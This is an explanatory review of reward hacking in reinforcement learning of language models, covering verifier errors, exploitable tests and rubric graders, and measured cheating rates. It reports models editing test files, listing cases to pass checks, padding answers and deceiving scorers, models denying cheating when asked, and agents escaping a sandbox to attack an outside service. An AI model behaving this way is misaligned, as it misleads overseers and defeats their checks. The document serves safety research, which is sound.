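In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) treats both user ratings and passing unit tests as proxies, the first for helpful conversation and the second for working code. He writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that each proxy covers only part of what people want, so a policy can learn to score well without doing the task. When cheating succeeds during training, the reward reinforces it.

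Some features of correctness checks make them easier to exploit. A test that misses a fault misses it every time, so the policy is consistently rewarded for that fault. In many coding tasks, the policy can also edit files, sometimes including the tests.

Developers also train against correctness checks for much longer than against preference rewards, because they trust the checks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 26 times as many steps as it trained R1 with preference rewards. A rare flaw in a verifier therefore has far more chances to affect training.

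### Which mistakes verifiers make

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and finds that the direction of the errors depends mainly on what a verifier checks and who built it.

Rules that match a final answer to a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On the MATH-500 competition problems, one such rule rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Many of these rejections come from differences in notation, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of reworded correct answers.

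Test suites more often produce false positives. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software faults with tests for each repair. On 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests although it was known to be wrong. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem someone wanted solved.

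Language models used as verifiers usually err toward accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. Some can be fooled by answers with no content. Answers consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase produced an average false positive rate of 80.6 percent in Llama-3-70B, but only 6.0 percent in OpenAI's o1.

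### Random errors and exploitable errors

A verifier's error rate doesn't determine how much harm it does in training. Suppose a verifier passes 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, at random. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours right answers. The errors only shrink the difference between them from 1 to 0.8. In general, the difference is

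$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the false positive rate and $\rho^{-}$ the false negative rate. Training should move towards correct answers if $J$ is positive, more slowly when it is small, and away from them if it is negative.

Now suppose one kind of wrong answer always passes. It earns 1.0, more than the 0.9 for a right answer. The table shows what happens to a policy that starts out giving right answers 50 percent of the time and this kind of wrong answer 1 percent of the time. It uses the same formula for the best policy as the earlier sycophancy example.

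| Tilt strength | Right answers | Wrong answers that always pass | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 93% | 3% | 0.87 |
| 25 | 80% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 50 | 25% | 75% | 0.97 |

The reward rises throughout, while correctness rises and then falls. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

Studies that found training tolerant of bad verifiers mostly tested random errors. Plesner and colleagues (2026) flipped pass and fail marks in both directions and drew new flips on each pass through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the marks for up to 15 percent of groups of answers kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run. Flipping 10 percent of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Plesner and colleagues note that real verifiers' errors are lopsided and persistent.

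In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were flipped.

The Qwen results call for some caution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones, and it could reproduce many of the test's problems from their opening words. It may have memorised part of the benchmark, which would make almost any reward look useful. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

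Egashira and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with exploitable ones in arithmetic tasks. When the verifier passed any answer that contained a particular trigger word, final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean verifier. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, probably because correct answers earned more reward. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the policy produced it at the start of training.

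### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, but Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found similar behaviour with a checker that already had a gap. They gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explained the difference. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car.

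The checker tested only whether an answer sorted the given trains correctly, so an answer that listed the eastbound trains by name passed even though it contained no rule. To detect such answers, the team renamed every train and car and checked the same answer again. A list of names fails this second check, while a rule about red cars, for example, still passes.

Models in the GPT-5 family and OLMo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, often gave lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without such rewards, never did. Across all models, 458 lists appeared in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. In some answers, the list was written to look like a rule, which would make it harder for a person to spot.

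These groups of models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the comparison alone can't show that RLVR was the cause. To isolate the effect of the checker, the team trained two copies of the same base model with the OLMo 3 recipe and changed only the checker. Under the original checker, the reward began to diverge from the stricter score about halfway through training, and the gap kept growing, reaching 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500, according to Gupta and Joshi. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

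The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it is strong evidence that a policy can learn to exploit an ordinary gap in a check and avoid the task. It also shows that closing the gap can remove the problem.

### Which flaws do damage

Most tasks have no perfect score against which to judge a flawed verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a task that has one. In this task, a set of access rules decides whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each one.

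A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. Its true score was high if it cited the features that mattered and left out the rest. The team trained it for 150 steps against verifiers with different flaws, while the exact program separately scored every answer.

The table shows scores on rules the model had not trained on. Every run started from a true score of 0.731. Selection error, measured before training, is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations.

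| Verifier used for training | Selection error | Verifier's own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score (average of two runs) | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough to decide the case? | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Did the answer cite the features that mattered? | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two verifiers in the middle rows never penalised irrelevant features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. In one case it cited eight features when three determined the outcome. This resembles a preference model's bias towards length, although the answers' word counts stayed normal.

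The verifier in the last row checked only the decision, as much of RLVR does. It had the highest selection error because it did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but the policy did not exploit it by padding. Nearly every answer soon had the right decision, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Other flaws in the verifier did little harm. Training with a verifier that confused a few related features still reached a true score of 0.844, because the confusion rarely changed which of two explanations ranked higher. Using a language model as the judge also did no harm in this task. Random errors weakened learning but did not cause padding.

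Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure from the selection error, a short trial run, and whether the verifier scored answers too high or too low. The verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough caused harm in all ten repeat runs, and clearly in seven. The amount of harm varied, and the results come from one narrow task, so the audit is better at identifying dangerous verifiers than at estimating the damage.

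### Leaky tests that training did not exploit

Natural gaps in a test suite may do less harm than this suggests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 Python tasks from MBPP, a public set of short programming problems. One group's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a larger set of about 105 per task. Zhang registered the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data.

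The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained with the larger set of tests did only 0.20 points better on new tasks after 400 steps. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

Some of the extra reward went to incorrect programs. Of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, about 48 percent were incorrect. The rest failed because the larger set had faults or unreasonable requirements. For two other model families, the figures were 45 and 63 percent.

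The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow after the first few training steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made, without teaching them to look for gaps in the checks.

One likely reason is that each mistake passed only on its own task. Similarly, an outdated reference for the moons question would reward "Jupiter" there but give the policy nothing it could use on other questions. Listing trains or padding an explanation works on every prompt, so each success reinforces the same habit.

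Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. Larger models trained for longer might find tricks that work across many test suites. Checking 16 sample programs per task predicted where the leaks would be, so a developer can find the weakest suites before training starts.

### What a verifier's own results cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a flawed verifier makes a policy worse. They assume that the verifier passes every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$, and a dot marks a rate of change during training. Correctness falls while reward rises if

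$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The pass rate on a correctness check can rise while the number of correct answers falls. This happens when the correctness lost because more of the passing answers are wrong exceeds the correctness gained because more answers pass. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60 to 70 percent while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 25 percent. The reward improves by 10 percentage points, but correct answers fall from 54 to 52.5 percent of all answers.

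Whether $q$ grows depends on how the policy's parameters link the different kinds of answer. For correct answers ($G$), wrong answers that pass ($H$) and answers that fail ($N$), let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of each kind. The wrong share grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)^\top (s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over failing ones also favour passing errors over correct answers. It can also be negative, which protects the policy. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so exploitation can be self-reinforcing, because the more passing errors a policy produces, the more they shape the next update.

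Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect these errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, answer, reward and gradient. Because training never uses an answer's true correctness, a run in which all the passing answers are correct would leave the same record as one in which some are wrong. For the same reason, no method that uses only this record can guarantee that fewer wrong answers pass without also risking correct ones. This applies to drift penalties and other limits on how the policy changes, such as gradient regularisation.

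The proof covers the worst case and assumes no outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. A programmer who reads the code, or a language model with knowledge of the subject, may well detect a cheat. Developers therefore need some independent check on the answers that pass.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of the answers that pass the verifier to see whether they are correct. They use the results to push the policy away from wrong answers that pass and towards correct ones. In a test with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the fall.

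### Inspecting and repairing a check

The best reply to the sceptics is that a developer can read a faulty check, fix it and rerun it on the same answers. Helff and colleagues' renaming check is a good example. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders for one set of agent tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the success rate. Repairing the 18 MBPP test suites that pass the most wrong answers would remove about half of the false positives Zhang measured.

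Preference models seem harder to repair in this way. When Baldo and colleagues retrained one on examples of the bad habits they had found, a new policy still got worse, and some of the old habits returned.

Retraining can make language-model verifiers harder to exploit, but they remain vulnerable. In one experiment in the review, researchers retrained a judge on the empty answers that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the policy no longer collapsed. But another search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. Judges that mark answers against written criteria have also been exploited.

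A repair also covers only the gaps someone has found. Gupta and Joshi count just seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. In their experiments, Egashira and colleagues had to use a perfect check on every second training step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Adding what people's answers look like

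A second signal can sometimes catch what a check misses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier with examples of good answers. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell these demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\,D(x,y)$$

where $V$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the answer is a demonstration. This is a form of gate.

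The team tested the method, VARL, on arithmetic puzzles in which the policy returned both a solution and the file of tests for it. The policy was supposed to leave the tests alone, but could earn the reward by changing them. With the verifier alone, it soon stopped solving the puzzles and changed the tests instead. With VARL, it solved about 60 percent of the puzzles legitimately, up from 20 percent, and cheated on about 1 percent. A drift penalty left the cheating rate above 96 percent at all three strengths the team tried.

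The discriminator discourages cheating because it keeps learning as the policy changes. An ideal discriminator gives each kind of answer a score of $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, where $\rho$ is its share of the demonstrations and $\pi$ its share of the policy's passing answers. If cheating answers make up 10 percent of the demonstrations and 90 percent of the policy's passing answers, a cheating answer gets 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back.

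The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, which cheated in 10 percent of them. The formula implies that the pressure against cheating disappears once the policy cheats as often as the demonstrations do, so the method depends on demonstrations that are mostly free of cheating. Cheating was also easy to detect, because the discriminator saw the altered test file. Damani and colleagues don't claim that VARL will always prevent reward hacking, and they found it hard to keep training stable.

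Human demonstrations helped with qualities that a check doesn't measure. On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent while keeping edits as small as those of human programmers. A model trained with tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program. Multiplying the two signals instead of adding them mattered most on the puzzles. When they were added, a cheating answer still earned the verifier's point, as with the sums in Peng and colleagues' approach.

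### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit a correctness check may also behave differently on other tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage as a coding agent.

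Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but not in agentic tasks. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third measure, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other behaviour, which suggests that the spread depended on the model treating the cheating as wrong.

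This result doesn't apply equally to every false positive. The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not teach a model that it is cheating, though Zhang did not test this.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of cheating that did minor harm. The models then cheated successfully on 78 percent of tasks where cheating did serious harm, up from 28 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to transfer.

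### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with those that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

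| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The newer models from Anthropic and Google cheat less than the older ones on the same test. Opus 5.5's rate is less than a third of Opus 5's, and Google's Gemini 4 models have rates from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. These estimates are rough because each version of a scenario ran only five times, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

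Other tests have had less favourable results, though their rates aren't comparable. Shetty and Jain (2025) judged that models cheated in 30 percent of their solutions on a code optimisation test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026), Thaman found reward hacking rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on rule-based rewards.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to find the cheating may have missed some cases.

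Rare cheating can still be serious. The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

The lower rates show that developers can train models that seldom cheat, at least on these tasks. The improvement could come from checks that are harder to exploit, from training against cheating, or from both. Developers haven't published enough detail about their rewards to tell which.

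### Comparing the two rewards under equal pressure

A fair comparison would train one copy of a policy against a preference model and another against a correctness check, using the same prompts and stopping at the same distance from the starting model. It would then use an independent standard to measure how much of each reward's gain reflected real improvement. No experiment seems to have done all of this with an ordinary preference model, and Gupta and Joshi's review mostly leaves such models out.

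Yin and colleagues came close to a fair comparison by using the same prompts and the same number of answers with both rewards, but they did not measure reward hacking or match how far the policies moved. Preference scores and pass marks also have different scales, so the same number of training steps doesn't mean equal optimisation pressure.

The closest evidence compares rule-based checkers with language-model judges. In a study by Huang and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a rule-based checker limited final accuracy because it rejected correct answers. With a judge trained for the task, the reward rose but diverged from true correctness around step 450. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments without regularisation also suggest that rules are harder to exploit, since the 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved at school mathematics when a rule supplied the reward and collapsed when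 a judge did.

These results support using simple answer-matching instead of a learned judge where a reference answer exists. They are weaker evidence about test suites or checks of cited reasons, which can have gaps that a policy learns to exploit on every prompt.

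## How far checking can reach into open-ended answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, but a developer can still check parts of the response. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a four-year-old's fever and wants a reply in under 80 words. The model writes, "Give paracetamol or ibuprofen at the dose for your child's weight, and offer plenty to drink. Do not give aspirin. Call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days, and get urgent help if your child is hard to wake or struggles to breathe."

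A script can count the reply's words, and a web search can confirm that young children should not take aspirin. Deciding whether the reply leaves out something important depends partly on judgement, and deciding whether it would calm a worried parent depends almost entirely on judgement.

Developers have four main ways to check an open-ended answer. They can run a script, compare the answer with a reference text, look up each factual claim, or have a language model mark the answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Each method relies more on judgement than the one before it.

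### Scripts and reference texts

Scripts work well for checking explicit constraints such as a word limit, but a policy can meet every constraint without answering the question, as Pyatkin and colleagues saw in the flower shop example. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends scripted checks to content by comparing each answer with good examples.

For each prompt, a language model reads a reference answer, lists its key points and picks out short keywords for each. The content reward is the average match over the $M$ key points:

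$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,\,|K_y^m|)}$$

Here $K_z^m$ lists the keywords for point $m$ in the order the reference uses them, and $K_y^m$ does the same for the policy's answer. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both lists in the same order. The language model also writes short Python scripts that test whether an answer resembles the reference in length and format. The total reward is the average of the content and style scores.

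This measures how closely an answer matches the reference, so a false answer can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the keywords for the moons question are "Saturn", "293", "Jupiter" and "115", all under one key point. The correct answer "Saturn" matches one of the four and scores 0.25. The false answer "Jupiter has 293 moons and Saturn has 115" matches two in the right order and scores 0.5.

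Even so, Jiang and colleagues' reward trained better policies than Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong preference model. Across five tests of open-ended answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 39.8 when trained with their reward and 37.3 when trained with Skywork-Reward-V2. Most of that lead came from two tests of instruction following, and on AlpacaEval 2 it was under 1 point. None of the five tests measures whether the claims in a long answer are true.

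### Looking up each claim

Unlike RewardAgent, automatic fact checkers such as VeriScore look up every claim in a long answer and use a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the answer's precision is $S/T$.

Precision alone makes a poor reward because an answer with one safe claim scores 100 percent, while an answer with 19 correct claims out of 20 scores 95. A policy can also raise its score by making vaguer claims, since "Saturn has many moons" is harder to refute than "Saturn has 293". The summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment became shorter and vaguer.

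Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for reinforcement learning that tries to close these gaps:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer to the starting model's}]$$

The first term is precision, calculated as the number of correct claims divided by the total number of claims plus 1. Adding 1 penalises very short answers, because an answer with a single correct claim scores 0.5, while one with 19 correct claims out of 20 scores 0.90. The second term rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from the starting model.

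The team sped up VeriScore from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of fact-seeking questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
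|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Without the judge, the policy raised its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge's comparison restored the win rate and lowered precision by less than 2 points. This supports combined rewards, because even when every claim was checked, the reward still needed something close to a preference score to keep the answers relevant.

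The size of the gains is less certain. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with each of five methods. None significantly beat the starting model on a shared set of tests, apart from two results on long answers. Their version of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, compared with about 20 points in the original study. But they used only a tenth of the original training, so their result can't refute the earlier one.

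Amatya and colleagues also found that 36 percent of that model's biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant. When they discounted irrelevant claims, measured precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Looking up claims therefore doesn't detect irrelevant ones, whether the lookup is used in a test or a reward.

Other teams change how the reward counts errors. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds up the correct claims and subtracts a fixed cost $\epsilon$ for every claim made:

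$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{T}(z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p - \epsilon$ on average, so with $\epsilon$ at 0.5 the policy gains only from claims that are more likely right than wrong. The formula still counts a trivial truth as much as an important one. For the medical model *Baichuan-M3* (2026), developers gave errors in core diagnostic statements a larger penalty than errors in marginal ones, because a policy could otherwise dilute its error rate with true statements of little value. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs a truthfulness score with a checklist of facts that the answer should cover.

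In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. By itself, this rule strongly favours answers with few claims. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of passing, an answer with one claim passes 95 percent of the time, but an answer with 20 claims passes only 36 percent of the time.

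The trained model made nearly as many correct claims as before, and the share of its claims that were wrong fell by 39.3 percent. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for a policy trained on VeriScore's graded score. The drift penalty probably helped, and the team also stopped training if the model's score on any general test fell by more than 10 percent.

### Marking an answer against a rubric

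Looking up claims can't reveal that the fever reply omits a warning sign. A rubric can, if its author thought to include one.

OpenAI used an early form of this method for safety. Its human raters had sometimes applied their own ideas of a good answer, such as favouring replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead wrote short statements such as "Response contains a short apology" and had a language model estimate the probability $\phi_i$ that each was true of an answer. They added these to the preference score:

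$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ on synthetic answers so that, for example, an ideal answer would outscore a judgmental refusal, and both would outscore harmful content. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. The table shows the percentage of the resulting policies' answers that passed when team members judged them.

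| Training | No unsafe content | No refusal of a safe request |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The rules gave a better balance than the human comparisons, which made the policy refuse too often. But the rules depended on a capable grader. The largest grader marked 93.6 percent of the statements correctly, while the smallest marked only 43.8 percent correctly. Dropping the preference score on safety prompts also made the policy refuse slightly more often.

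OpenAI's rules applied to broad types of request, but in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues gave each prompt its own rubric and trained policies with GRPO. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, one of the ways they computed the reward was as a weighted sum of the rubric marks.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar sum that also allows negative criteria:

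$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the language model marks criterion $k$ as true and 0 if not. An answer gains points for meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones.

The next table applies this formula, with an invented rubric, to the fever reply and to a longer reply. The longer reply adds a third warning sign and a false claim that antibiotics cure most childhood fevers.

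| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to give aspirin | 5 | yes | yes |
| Names a suitable medicine and says to dose by weight | 4 | yes | yes |
| Lists at least three signs that need urgent help | 3 | no | yes |
| Says when to call a doctor | 2 | yes | yes |
| Contains a false medical claim | −2 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 13/16 = 0.81 | 14/16 = 0.88 |

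The longer reply, which contains a false claim, gets the higher reward even though every mark in the table is accurate. A careless marker could cause a different error by counting the short reply's two warning signs as three, which would raise its reward to 1.

### When the marker is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to mark its answers against rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers but had no part in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent of both.

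Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Marker used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini to about the same extent as the smaller one.

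The marker wrongly gave credit about equally often for answers that met only part of a compound criterion, only implied a required point, or gave a related idea instead of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been correct. This is less of a concern for GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the experts less often and whose rate of rejected credits rose sharply during training.

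The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They sampled answers from the policy while showing it the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric, relative to with it. This measure closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them in all four main runs. The training reward gave no such warning when GPT-4o-mini was the marker.

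### When the rubric is incomplete

Accurate marking doesn't help if the rubric gives too little weight to the answers' flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged without them.

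The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

"Rubric-free" is a slightly misleading name, because these judges had written instructions too. Their prompt defined the first five qualities in the table and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the original model's style. No doctors or patients compared the answers, so the experiment is clearer evidence of a conflict between two automated standards than of which answers would help people.

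The conflict was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, most judges preferred the trained policy on 68 percent of prompts when judging with the rubric, and the original model on 57 percent when judging without it. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced than the training rubrics, which may explain the difference. In the training rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6 percent went to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it might mislead. In HealthBench's rubrics, the shares are 76.1 and 22.5 percent.

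Such a rubric brings back the bias towards length. Suppose another sentence in the fever reply has a 30 percent chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 points and a 10 percent chance of introducing the first false claim, which loses 2 points. On average, the sentence adds 0.7 points before the total is scaled. After the first false claim, further ones lose no more points, because the criterion on false claims is either met or not.

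During the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met more of the criteria that reward the presence of content, up from 27.6 to 42.5 percent by weight, but slightly fewer of those that penalise faults. For the same prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of false claims was no higher, so the extra errors came mostly from saying more. These are correlations, and the team did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the problem. Dynalize offers one way to cover faults missing from the rubrics, since it adds penalties as new faults appear.

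### Which flaws a policy exploits

A language-model judge may have many biases, and training won't exploit all of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer contained particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health.

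The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the health run that rewarded self-praise, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Such damage might not show up on general tests. On the other dataset, instruction following was 23.7 percent after self-praise training and 33.3 percent after unbiased training, yet the self-praise policy scored 2 points higher on Arena-Hard.

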